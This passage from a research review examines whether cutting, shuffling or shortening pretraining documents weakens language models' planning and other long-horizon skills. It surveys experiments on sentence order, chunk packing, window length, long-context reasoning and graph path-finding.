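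GLUE consists largely of sentence-pair tests, including MNLI and QQP, so models that saw related sentences together have an advantage. It doesn't test whether a model can follow an argument or plan a story. Still, Krishna and colleagues found a much larger effect from separating sentences than Lee and colleagues found from shuffling them, although the two groups used different models and tests.

### What sentence order can teach

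A model may ignore sentence order because the order contains little information, or because its training never required using it. Lee and colleagues tested the second possibility by training a model, SLM, to recover the order of sentences. It received up to 20 sentences at a time, shuffled in half of the training batches, and had to pick out the original first sentence, then the second, and so on, while also filling in hidden words as BERT does. To succeed, it had to match answers to questions, resolve pronouns, and work out which event had to come first.

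Training SLM to put shuffled sentences back in order greatly improved its results over BERT's. Accuracy at placing a missing sentence rose from 53.1% for BERT to 72.4% for SLM after a million training steps, and accuracy at judging whether a passage was coherent rose from 58.9% to 75.4%. The missing-sentence test closely resembles SLM's training task, so some improvement was expected. But the score on the second version of SQuAD, which doesn't test sentence order, also rose from 79.4 to 83.7. A version trained on shuffled sentences without having to reorder them reached only 80.4. Sentence order contains useful information, and BERT's usual training left much of it unused.

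In *DEPTH*, Bamberger, Glick and colleagues (2024) added the same kind of reordering task to the training of T5, a model that reads a damaged passage and writes out the missing parts. They trained versions with 220 million parameters from scratch. Accuracy at placing a missing sentence was 55.5% with the reordering task and 40.9% without it, and accuracy at judging coherence was 76.2% with it and 63.3% without it.

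The reason for these gains is less clear than it is for SLM. DEPTH never got more than 5% of the shuffled sentences right during training. It also had special tokens that summarised each sentence, and limits on which tokens could attend to which. Some of the improvement may have come from these features rather than from learning the order.

The standard T5, which had trained on more than a trillion tokens without ever reordering sentences, scored 58.1% and 80.5% on the same two tests, beating DEPTH trained from scratch on both. So enough ordinary training can apparently teach a model a good deal about how sentences fit together. When Bamberger and colleagues continued training from the standard T5, the reordering task still improved sentence placement (65.6% against 59.5%) but made almost no difference to judgments of coherence.

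A small model trained for a short time may lose nothing when its sentences are shuffled, because it would not have learned to use their order in that time anyway. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that sentence order doesn't matter. Likewise, a trial of structure removal on a small model could find no effect on long-horizon skills because the model would not have acquired them even from intact data.

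### Small chunks in tiny windows

The closest experiment to cutting documents into chunks used extremely short chunks. In *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 99 million words of Wikipedia. They cut the text into fixed-length units, shuffled them, then joined or split them to fill the training windows. The main comparison used windows of 64 tokens, roughly two or three sentences.

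One method joined all the text into a single stream before cutting it into units. The other cut each paragraph separately and padded its last unit, so that no unit contained text from two paragraphs.

| Length of shuffled unit | What a 64-token window holds | Final perplexity, one stream | Final perplexity, paragraphs cut separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | Four unrelated pieces | 207 | 175 |
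| 32 tokens | Two unrelated pieces | 157 | 134 |
| 64 tokens | One piece | 118 | 103 |
| 128 tokens | Half of a longer piece | 120 | 104 |
| 256 tokens | A quarter of a longer piece | 121 | 106 |

Units shorter than the window made perplexity much worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the unit should be as long as the window, because shorter units break up the context. This is reasonable advice on training, but the higher perplexity is weak evidence that the models lost a skill, because it was measured on the training text itself. A model trained on 16-token pieces was also scored on 16-token pieces. No model can predict the start of an unrelated piece from the end of the one before it, so perplexity would rise even if the model had learned English just as well.

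Moving from 64-token to 32-token units raised the average loss by ln(157/118), or about 0.29 per token, which comes to about 18 over a whole window. Each window gained only one join. Spread over the 32 tokens after that join, the increase is roughly 0.57 per token. Those tokens had lost the 32 relevant tokens that used to come before them, which alone could plausibly explain an increase of that size. Separating the effect of missing context from differences between the models would have required testing all the models on the same intact text.

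The results for other window lengths support the same conclusion. With 32-token units, final perplexity was 157 in windows of 64 tokens and 160 in windows of 128, but only 91 in windows of 32. The longest connected piece of text was 32 tokens in all three cases. However, the shortest windows never contained unrelated text, and the model trained on them received about 28,000 parameter updates, twice as many as the others. Both differences probably lowered its perplexity. A perplexity of 157 is therefore a poor measure of what a model can learn from 32-token fragments.

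Gaps of one or two points in the table could easily be noise, because the 64-token model has a final perplexity of 118 there but 110 elsewhere in the paper, with what appears to be the same set-up. Still, units longer than the window seem to have brought no large benefit. They kept neighbouring windows next to each other in the training sequence, but the model could not use text from one window when predicting text in another.

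None of this bears directly on planning or plot, because most of the paragraphs were shorter than 200 tokens and even the intact windows were too short to hold a procedure of many steps. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* gives better evidence that cutting up documents does harm. It compared best-fit packing, which breaks up fewer documents, with ordinary packing in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and context windows of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Across 22 tasks, including reading comprehension, summarisation and programming, the models trained on fewer broken documents did better and made up fewer facts.

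A model trained on documents that were cut up on purpose might be less truthful as well as worse at long tasks. The loss of truthfulness would likely come from cuts that separate a statement from whatever supports it. When a chunk of a recipe mentions "the reserved flour" but the earlier step is missing, training rewards the model for referring to something that isn't in its context. Deliberate cutting would add many more examples of this kind.

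### Chunks that share a long window

Splitting documents can have the opposite effect when the window is long enough to hold all the pieces. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on windows of 64,000 tokens but has only articles of 2,000 tokens. Thirty-two articles placed end to end fill a window. Text more than 2,000 tokens back belongs to a different article and rarely helps predict the next token, so training does little to teach the model to use it.

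Now the developer cuts each article in half and places all thirty-two first halves before all thirty-two second halves. The second half of the first article begins about 31,000 tokens after its first half ends, and the text just before it is about something else. If the model's attention mechanism happens to give weight to the article's first half, the model's predictions improve, and training strengthens whatever produced that match. Over many examples, the model learns to find relevant text by its content across tens of thousands of tokens, although no document in the collection is longer than 2,000 tokens.

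If the second halves had gone into a different window, no adjustment of attention could have found the first halves.

Zhao and colleagues used this method, with chunks in their original order, to produce the improvement in retrieval described earlier. Most of that improvement came at fairly short distances. Accuracy at finding a requested line rose from 68% to 93% in inputs of 1,000 tokens and from 45% to 79% in inputs of 2,000 tokens, but only from 6% to 13% in inputs of 64,000 tokens. The model gained this long-range ability with little harm to its general predictions, as its loss on ordinary English text rose only from 2.094 to 2.101. Cutting each document into four or eight pieces worked about as well as cutting it into two.

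*NExtLong*, a method that Gao, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, cuts a document into chunks and inserts passages from other documents on similar subjects between them. The model then can't find the right chunk by topic alone, and has to distinguish the true continuation from text that merely resembles it.

Tian and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested chunks both in and out of order. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model already trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then continued its next-token pretraining on 20 billion tokens in windows of 128,000. The table shows the average score on the RULER benchmark at a length of 128,000 tokens.

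| Arrangement of the training text | RULER score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole documents, end to end | 65.9 |
| Whole documents, with attention between documents blocked | 72.0 |
| Documents halved and interleaved, as in Zhao and colleagues | 71.0 |
| Chunks mixed, original order kept | 75.0 |
| Chunks mixed, original order kept, no listing task | 74.3 |
| Chunks mixed, original order not kept | 73.0 |

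Removing the listing task, in which the model puts a document's chunks in sequence, lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so most of the improvement came from mixing the chunks. Putting the chunks out of order lowered the score by 2 points, but the model still scored 7 points higher than the one trained on whole documents placed end to end. Cutting documents into many 1,000-token pieces helped less, but the score of 68.9 was still higher than with whole documents.

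Blocking attention between unrelated documents narrows the advantage of disordered chunks over intact documents. It raised the score for intact documents to 72.0, only a point below the score for disordered chunks. The comparison shows that a model can keep and even improve its long-range retrieval while training on chunks in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that scrambling documents is generally good for a model.

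The 2 points lost to shuffling came almost entirely from tasks that involve counting frequent words, where the average fell from 29.9 to 17.4. The score for finding planted facts stayed the same, at just over 90, and the score for answering questions fell from 48 to 46. It isn't obvious why the order of chunks should affect counting. None of these tasks requires planning or keeping a long story consistent, so they don't measure whether those abilities suffered.

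Tian and colleagues also say that their method adapts abilities the model already has, and they do not expect it to teach new ones, such as solving complex problems within a long context. Qwen2 was originally pretrained on whole documents, and about 70% of the text in the new training came from documents of 32,000 tokens or fewer. A model trained only on disordered chunks from the start might not do as well. No one seems to have trained such a model at a realistic size.

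Rearranging text within a window can also teach a model to work towards a known ending. Tian and colleagues mention an older technique, fill-in-the-middle training, which cuts a document into three parts and reorders them so that the model sees the beginning and the end before it writes the middle. Developers use it to teach models to edit code. Writing a passage that has to lead to a given ending is a simple form of planning, so a careless shuffle might strengthen one of the skills a developer was trying to remove.

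Since sharing a window matters more than order, a developer who wants to remove structure has to keep related chunks in separate windows. Shuffling chunks across a very large collection usually does this. *Moby-Dick* makes 139 chunks of 2,048 tokens, which form 9,591 possible pairs. A collection of a trillion tokens fills about 7.8 million windows of 128,000 tokens, so any given pair has roughly one chance in 7.8 million of sharing a window, and the expected number of such pairs from the novel is about 0.001. If the developer instead shuffles the data a billion tokens at a time, there are only about 7,800 windows, and on average more than one pair from the novel will share one. The number would be much higher for repeated texts, or for chunks of the same book that are stored next to each other and shuffled only locally.

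## Does pretraining on short windows remove long-horizon skills?

A pretraining window of 1,024 tokens cuts every longer document into separate pieces, so experiments on window length are the nearest thing to large-scale tests of structure removal. Researchers ran these experiments to save computation and raise benchmark scores, and they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Models trained on shorter windows usually did as well or better on ordinary tasks, but they failed on inputs longer than those they had trained on, mostly at finding facts in them. Nobody seems to have measured planning or storytelling in the same way.

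### The same documents in shorter pieces

One experiment in *Dataset Decomposition* comes very close to the idea of putting chunks in separate windows. The Apple group took 8,192-token sequences, each from a single document, cut each into eight 1,024-token pieces, and shuffled the pieces across the whole collection. Each piece filled its own training window. The group trained models with 1 billion parameters for about 17 billion tokens each, on either the intact sequences or the pieces.

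Cutting these documents into pieces removed every link of 1,024 tokens or more within them, yet the models trained on the pieces scored 2.6 points higher on average across 14 ordinary tests of common sense, language, reading and general knowledge. Repeated runs typically differed by about 0.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

But most of the 14 tests are short, so the group also tested longer inputs by giving models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The table shows results for models with 1 billion parameters trained on about 103 billion tokens. The models' training sequences differed in length, and so partly in content, because long and short documents tend to come from different sources.

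| Length of training sequences | Ordinary tests | 10 passages, about 2,000 tokens | 20 passages, about 4,000 tokens | 30 passages, about 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 only | 54.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 64 to 2,048 | 53.1 | 23.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 to 8,192 | 54.0 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 18.1 |
| 64 to 8,192, in natural proportions | 54.0 | 26.7 | 20.7 | 18.5 |

The model trained only on 1,024-token sequences matched the best models on ordinary tests but scored only 0.2% on the long ones. A model that answered from memory without using the passages would probably score higher, so this one seems to have broken down completely on long inputs. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of selectivity, meaning a large loss in one skill with little loss in others, than it first appears.

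The likely cause is how they represent position. Like most current models, they use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. A model trained on 1,024 tokens has never compared tokens 5,000 positions apart, and the unfamiliar angles can disrupt its attention. This failure shows that the model can't read a long input, but not whether it could plan a long task if it could read one.

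The paper's main proposal keeps some long sequences. It splits each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so a document of 1,300 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256, 16 and 4. Training repeatedly cycles from mostly short pieces to more long ones. With a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, a model trained this way scored 54.4 on ordinary tests and 30.9 on long-context tests, compared with 51.5 and 27.5 for a model trained with ordinary packing in 8,192-token windows.

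The order of lengths also matters. A model trained in a single cycle from short to long scored 54.1 on ordinary tests and 27.0 on the questions with many passages. Reversing the order with the same text lowered the scores to 50.3 and 19.6.

### Growing the window during training

*SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, varying only the window length, from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Models with shorter windows had higher average scores on nine ordinary tests. Perplexity was also better with shorter windows at 120 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters, but *SkyLadder* measured it with only 512 tokens of context. This is fair to the model with the smallest window, but it doesn't measure how well the models use more distant text.

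To keep the benefits of both, they started with a small window and enlarged it a little at every step. At step t of their standard schedule,

window = min(8,192, 32 + ⌊t/8⌋) tokens,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The window reaches 8,192 tokens after about 64 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. The table compares this schedule, and a faster one for the larger window, with training at full length throughout. The long-context score combines questions about 30 passages with tasks from RULER.

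| Model and final window | Ordinary tests, fixed window | Ordinary tests, growing window | Long-context tests, fixed window | Long-context tests, growing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 46.3 | 50.0 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| 1 billion parameters, 32,768 tokens | 50.7 | 54.3 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 8,192 tokens | 57.0 | 60.5 | 15.8 | 19.3 |

The rows use different collections of web text, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In two of the three rows, the model trained on fewer long windows did better even on long inputs. Models evidently don't need to see links between distant parts of a text early in training, at least for these tests.

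Models seem to need long windows for more than a brief period at the end of pretraining. *SkyLadder* reports that a model trained in 4,096-token windows for about 97 billion tokens, then in 32,768-token windows for the last 3 billion, scored 52.9 on ordinary tests but only 2.7 on long-context ones. The paper attributes this to the abrupt change. The small amount of long-window training may matter just as much, since other developers have successfully extended finished models by using more of it.

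The same pattern appeared in code, where a function may depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short functions. Among models with 1 billion parameters trained on Python, one with a fixed window of 8,192 tokens solved 22.0% of the problems, one with a fixed window of 32,768 solved 17.7%, and one whose window grew to 32,768 during training solved 21.3%. These problems are far too short to show whether a model can plan changes across a large program.

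### Why a short window can help

Short windows have an advantage even though they use less computation for the same number of training tokens. The model compares each token with fewer earlier ones when the window is short. With a fixed window of 32,768 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model trained by Zhu and colleagues used more than twice as much computation as with one of 8,192, but its ordinary scores were lower. Zhu and colleagues also ruled out position encoding as the explanation, because short windows still gave lower perplexity without it.

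Part of the advantage of short windows probably comes from most ordinary test questions being short too. Half the predictions in a 1,024-token window use fewer than 512 earlier tokens, compared with one in sixteen in an 8,192-token window, so a model trained on short windows has had much more practice at predicting text with little before it. *Dataset Decomposition* supports this explanation, because the training sequences that worked best for reading tests with longer passages were longer than those that worked best for tests of common sense or general knowledge.

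A model can also rely on its context instead of learning facts. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) suggest in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that this happens when training windows contain a lot of useful information. Suppose a model has to predict the name of Ahab's ship in *Moby-Dick*. If the window contains an earlier mention of the *Pequod*, the model can copy the name. With a shorter window that omits the mention, it can predict the name only if its parameters already link Ahab to the *Pequod*, so training rewards the model for storing that link.

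They tested this on books of at least 65,536 tokens each, so that a longer window almost always meant more text from the same book. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using seven window lengths from 512 to 32,768. Scores on short tests of language understanding and general knowledge peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192. Both the gain and the decline disappeared in a control that kept the sequences the same length but removed the long-range context.

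The theoretical part of the paper shows why a long window could reduce what a model stores. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's parameters must hold to keep its error at or below ρ with a window of k tokens. For a longer window of m tokens,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with the longer window can always ignore the extra text and behave like one with the shorter window. The inequality doesn't say that training will find the solution that stores less. Better evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, law, economics and psychology. When Uzunoglu and colleagues included more documents from the right subject during training, the models became better at answering with helpful documents and worse at answering without any.

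If short windows lead a model to store more facts in its parameters, a developer who cuts up documents to make the model safer by weakening its planning might also strengthen its memory for dangerous facts in those documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test dangerous knowledge, and the differences in their pretraining experiment came from fairly small models. But the possibility is a good reason to test knowledge as well as planning after any such intervention.

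Very short windows can also hurt performance. With books, performance improved as the window grew from 512 to about 2,048 tokens, while Zhu and colleagues' web models did best with the shortest windows. Document length may explain the difference. The average document in the web collection behind *Dataset Decomposition* has only 598 tokens, so a 512-token window leaves much of the typical page intact. The best window length can also depend on the skill, even in small models. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on 100 million words and found that short sequences were enough for grammar, but longer ones helped with analogies between word forms.

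### Long windows without long documents

A longer window doesn't necessarily contain longer documents. In the web collection the Apple group used, a token in an 8,192-token window was preceded by an average of only 930 tokens from its own document. An experiment that compares window lengths can therefore vary how much unrelated text a model receives while barely varying the number of long-range links.

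This is the main limitation of a comparison that Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) ran in *RLP* as a check on a different training method. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3-1.7B, which its developers had already trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, in windows of either 8,192 or 32,768 tokens. The text was almost entirely short documents. Average scores were 32.9 with the shorter window and 30.8 with the longer one. Most of the difference came from mathematics, where the averages were 36.9 and 31.6.

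The extra training improved the model's mathematical skill with either window, but less with the longer one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 54.2% before this training, 72.9% after training with the shorter window and 60.4% after training with the longer one. With so few long documents, the experiment can't show what long-range links contribute to reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the longer window affected the scores by changing the optimisation, including the effective batch size (the amount of text behind each update).

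The explanation in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* can't account for this result either, because it requires windows to contain useful distant text, and these had very little. Longer windows can evidently lower scores for more than one reason.

Collecting only long documents causes a different problem. In *Adapting Pretrained Text-to-Text Models for Long Text Sequences*, Xiong, Gupta and colleagues (2022) continued training BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, on several collections. One contained naturally long or continuous text, including books, news, film subtitles and interview transcripts. Another, C4, contained general web pages, which they joined at random to make long sequences. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on meeting transcripts (QMSum), research papers (Qasper), and books and other long stories (QuALITY and NarrativeQA).

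| Extra pretraining | QMSum | Qasper | QuALITY | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 20.4 |
| Long documents only | 34.7 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Web pages joined at random | 36.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 21.6 |

Training on long documents alone lowered three of the four scores. It raised the score on NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, but training on randomly joined web pages raised it slightly more. Xiong and colleagues think variety explains this, since long documents come from a narrow range of sources, which NarrativeQA resembles. Joining related web pages instead of random ones did not help. The experiment shows that variety of text can matter more than length, but it doesn't isolate the value of long-range links, because the long documents and the joined web pages differ in their words as well as their structure.

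A second comparison comes closer to isolating length. Xiong and colleagues trained only on web pages joined at random, in sequences of either 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The longer sequences raised the score on Qasper from 32.9 to 34.6 and on QMSum from 36.7 to 37.0. Most of the extra context came from unrelated pages, so the improvement can't have come mainly from longer arguments or stories. Long windows seem to help partly by giving a model practice with long inputs and distant positions, whatever the text is about. The researchers also changed the batch size and the share of hidden words, which may account for some of the difference.

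*Dataset Decomposition* supports the same conclusion. When the Apple group prevented tokens from attending to other documents in an 8,192-token window, accuracy on questions with 30 passages fell from 20.5% to 16.0%. Tian and colleagues found that blocking attention between documents improved RULER scores, but they were extending a larger model that had already trained on long sequences. Unrelated text may help a model learn to handle long inputs if it has had little training on them, but mostly distract a model that has already had plenty.

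A developer who removes structure but keeps a long window could therefore end up with a model that reads long inputs fairly well. To prevent that, the developer would also have to shorten the window, and the model would then lose useful abilities such as answering questions about long reports.

### Do longer windows improve reasoning or only retrieval?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether long-context ability improves reasoning. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which supports inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, and made versions with different bases for the rotary position encoding. A larger base makes the rotation angles change more slowly with position, so distances the model never trained on produce angles closer to those it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each version on the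 same worked solutions to mathematical problems and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Base multiplied by | Estimated usable context | Finding a planted fact in 32,000 tokens | MATH500 before fine-tuning | MATH500 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 tokens | 0 | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 21,000 tokens | 3.8 | 20.4% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 32,000 tokens | 77.1 | 17.3% | 59.4% |
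| 64 | 17,000 tokens | 35.0 | 14.2% | 57.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the version with the best long-context ability was worse at mathematics than the original, but afterwards it was 4.6 points better. The same reversal occurred on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, which are short. That version scored 51.4% before fine-tuning, when the original scored 54.4%, and 74.3% afterwards, when the original scored 71.1%.

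Short questions can still require a long context, because the fine-tuned models write out long solutions. On MATH500, the solutions from the version with the original base averaged about 12,000 tokens, well beyond the 9,000 it could use reliably. Some of the training solutions were up to 16,000 tokens long. Multiplying the base by 4 gave the model enough usable context to cover them. That step produced nearly half of the total gain, even though the model still almost never found a fact in 32,000 tokens. In these experiments, Yang, Liu and colleagues changed the position encoding without any additional pretraining, so the most natural explanation is that the extended models could keep track of their own work, rather than that training on long documents had taught them to reason.

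*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a model that did receive such training. It tested successive versions of Qwen2.5-7B as the model's developers extended its window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Each test filled 32,000 tokens with invented biographies. Retrieval questions asked for details such as a person's hobby, while reasoning questions required comparing ages or following a connection from one biography to another. Retrieval accuracy rose quickly and peaked after about 4,000 training steps, but reasoning accuracy improved only slightly and stayed near 10%.

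This result depends partly on how the researchers sorted the tasks. Performance on subtracting one person's age from another's improved along with retrieval, so they grouped it with the retrieval tasks. The model could already do the arithmetic and needed only to find the two birth dates. Long-window training had made an existing skill usable over a longer input. If other reasoning skills were too weak before this training, better access to the text would not have helped them much.

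The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. One of the reasoning tasks is to say which of two people is older, and random guessing would get that right half the time. If the average includes this task, the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Scores that low can hide real differences between versions of a model, because every version fails most of the questions.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model fine-tuned to reason could sustain a long solution to a short problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested whether a model without that fine-tuning could reason about facts scattered through a long input. A larger usable context can help with the first task and do little for the second. Neither group compared models pretrained from scratch with and without long-range links, so neither result shows that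 models learn to reason from such links.

The result from Yang, Liu and colleagues is discouraging for structure removal. They also took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, multiplied its position base by 16 and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. It then solved 26.7% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, versus 15.0% when they fine-tuned it without changing the base. Changing one setting and doing a modest amount of fine-tuning removed much of the limit that the short window had placed on the model's reasoning.

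### Planning, stories and agents

A search of papers from 2026 found none that measured how planning, story coherence or performance on agent tasks changes with the length of the pretraining window. Several similar papers vary something other than window length.

*TimeWarp* (2026) varied the training window of an agent that operates websites, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, but only for fine-tuning on demonstrations. The underlying model, Qwen-3 4B, had already finished pretraining. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can follow a situation as it changes, which long plans and stories both require. On an easier class of problems, 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% accuracy, which slipped as sequences approached the pretraining length and dropped noticeably beyond it. On a harder class, models did no better than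 chance on sequences of every length, and a lack of context can't explain the failures on short ones. The study varied the length of the tests and did not compare models with different pretraining windows.

Other studies varied the window when the model is in use. In *No Reset* (2026), agents worked through a series of software tasks in one continuous session. Raising the window to 1 million tokens let them keep up to 900,000 tokens of their history. This worsened the results of every model tested, by 15.1 percentage points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) had a model solve puzzles by writing intermediate results to an external record. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, the text passed to the model at each step stayed almost the same length while the full solution grew. This is another example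 of a model working from notes, but neither study shows how a model acquires that ability.

According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B's developers did nearly all its pretraining in windows of 4,096 tokens and extended the window to 32,768 only in a final stage. Leading developers don't publish their full recipes, but if they also start with short windows, the models that now complete day-long software tasks spent most of their pretraining on pieces of text far too short to contain one. In that case, short windows early in training would not have stopped those models from acquiring long-horizon skills later, so a developer relying on structure removal would have to control the later stages of training as well.

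## Can a model plan further than any sequence it was trained on?

Sometimes it can. Documents cut into chunks still contain most of the links between neighbouring steps, so removing structure weakens planning only if a model can't join those links into a longer plan. Researchers have tested this on artificial graphs, where they can list the routes a model saw in training. In some experiments, models learned the individual links but often took a wrong turn when a route combined several training sequences. In others, models that memorised one link at a time formed a map of the whole graph and found routes they had never seen.

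### Plans as paths

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, which here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way edges. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. Many planning problems fit this description. In Blocksworld, a standard test of planning, each node is an arrangement of coloured blocks and each edge is a move of one block.

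A planner needs two kinds of information about a graph. Adjacency records the single steps: A(i, k) is 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k, and 0 otherwise. Reachability records where those steps can eventually lead: R(t, k) is 1 if some path leads from k to the target t, and 0 otherwise. The path-finding rule in *ALPINE* uses both. At node i, with target t, choose any next node k for which

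A(i, k) = 1 and R(t, k) = 1,

and repeat until k is the target. A driver at a junction does much the same, taking a road that leaves the junction and leads towards the right city.

Wang and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on sequences that name a starting node, a target and then a path between them. For example, the sequence for a route from a to c through b is "a c a b c". In the test, the model was given a new pair of start and target nodes and had to write a valid path between them. Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer model can store all of A and R and follow the rule almost without error if its internal vectors are large enough for the graph. So when a large enough model fails, the cause is what it learned rather than a lack of capacity.

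### What next-token training stores

To find out what such a model learns, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version with one layer. When it is at node i and has target t, it gives each possible next node k a score:

score(k) = M(i, k) + V(t, k).

Nodes with higher scores get higher probabilities. Training adjusts M and V, two tables of numbers that can come to represent adjacency and reachability. The simplification seems reasonable because ordinary one-layer models also put almost all their attention on the target when predicting the next node.

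Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. For V(t, k), the slope of the loss is

slope = (how often the model expects k to come next on the way to t) − (how often k does come next on the way to t),

with both counts taken over the whole training set. Suppose k never comes next on any training path to t. The second count is then zero and the slope is always positive, so training keeps lowering V(t, k). It does this if k can't reach t, and it does the same if k can reach t by a route that no single training path followed.

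Next-token training stores only observed reachability, meaning the model learns that node k leads to node t only if k appeared, after the starting node, on a training path to t. Storing a true but unobserved connection would make the model's predictions fit the training data less well.

Wang and colleagues checked this on a ten-node graph with three training sets. The first held only single-edge paths, the second added 20% of the longer paths, and the third held every path. The learned M matched the true adjacency table in all three cases, but the learned V matched only the reachability observed in each set. With single-edge paths, the only node observed to lead to a target is the target itself, so V contained almost nothing useful, even though the edges together imply every route in the graph. The experiment examined the learned M and V and did not measure how often the models found a path.

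### A route with one wrong turn

Observed reachability isn't always enough. Suppose a graph has the edges a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e, plus a dead end, a→x. The training data contain three paths.

| Training path | Edges it adds to M | What it adds to V |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a→b and b→c | b and c lead to c |
| c, d, e | c→d and d→e | d and e lead to e |
| a, x | a→x | x leads to x |

The model then has to find a path from a to e. It has learned that edges lead from a to b and x, but training has lowered both V(e, b) and V(e, x), because neither node appeared on a path to e. Nothing it learned favors b over x, so any preference would come from incidental details, such as how often each training path appeared. It might also jump straight to d, because V(e, d) is high, although no edge leads from a to d.

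Even c doesn't count as a node that leads to e, because it was given as the start of that path and the model never had to predict it on the way to e.

If the model chooses b, it can reach e by taking the only exit from each of b, c and d. Without the dead end, a would also have only one exit, so adjacency alone would be enough to get from a to e. Training on fragments makes planning hard at a fork when the goal lies beyond every fragment that passes through it.

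Wang and colleagues tested this limit on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, using models with up to six layers. They sorted the test pairs by the number of steps from the start to the nearest node from which a training path led to the target. In the example above, that number is three, from a to d. Accuracy was usually much lower when the number was two or more, and adding layers did not solve the problem.

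*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on random graphs of 100 nodes. Accuracy was 92.6% at zero steps, 86.6% at one, 63.8% at two and 30.8% at three or more. The training data included every edge as a one-step path, so missing edges can't explain the drop. Some successes at longer distances were probably luck, since a node in such a graph often has several outgoing edges on paths to the target.

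Accuracy over all the test pairs was still 89.3%, because few pairs required joining several training sequences. The overall score hid a large failure on those few pairs, much as perplexity on a long novel can. In *ALPINE*'s own Blocksworld test, the models reached nearly 100% accuracy, but no test pair was two or more steps from what they had seen in training, so that score doesn't measure this limit.

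### A map built from single links

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. The researchers used a star-shaped graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a central node. The model receives the node at the tip of one arm and has to write the path from the centre to that tip. The first step is hard because the model has to pick the right arm out of as many as 10,000. After that, each node has only one way forward.

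The training data contained every edge as a separate pair of nodes, along with the paths for 75% of the arms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested models on the other arms, whose paths were not in the training data. On a graph of about 50,000 nodes, where a random guess would be right 0.01% of the time, models chose the correct first step with up to 100% accuracy. They did so even when training on the paths covered only the first step.

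A model that stored the edges as a lookup table should find this very hard. It would have to look up the node before the tip, then the node before that, and so on back to the centre, all before writing anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model had stored the edges in another way. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a lookup table, the embeddings can be arbitrary, because a separate table W records which nodes are neighbours:

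score(u, v) = embedding(u) · W · embedding(v).

In what they call geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the information:

score(u, v) = embedding(u) · embedding(v).

The product is large when two embeddings point in similar directions. Since neighbours need high scores, each node ends up close to its neighbours, and these links pull a whole arm into a cluster. To choose the first step, the model needs only to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most like that of the tip, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that these clusters could not form, the model failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

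Why training produces a map instead of a lookup table is an open question. In a test on tiny graphs, a lookup table could form within two training steps, while a map took about 100. A map also isn't a more compact way to store the edges of sparse graphs such as the star. Training objectives don't explain it either, because maps also formed in models trained only on edges.

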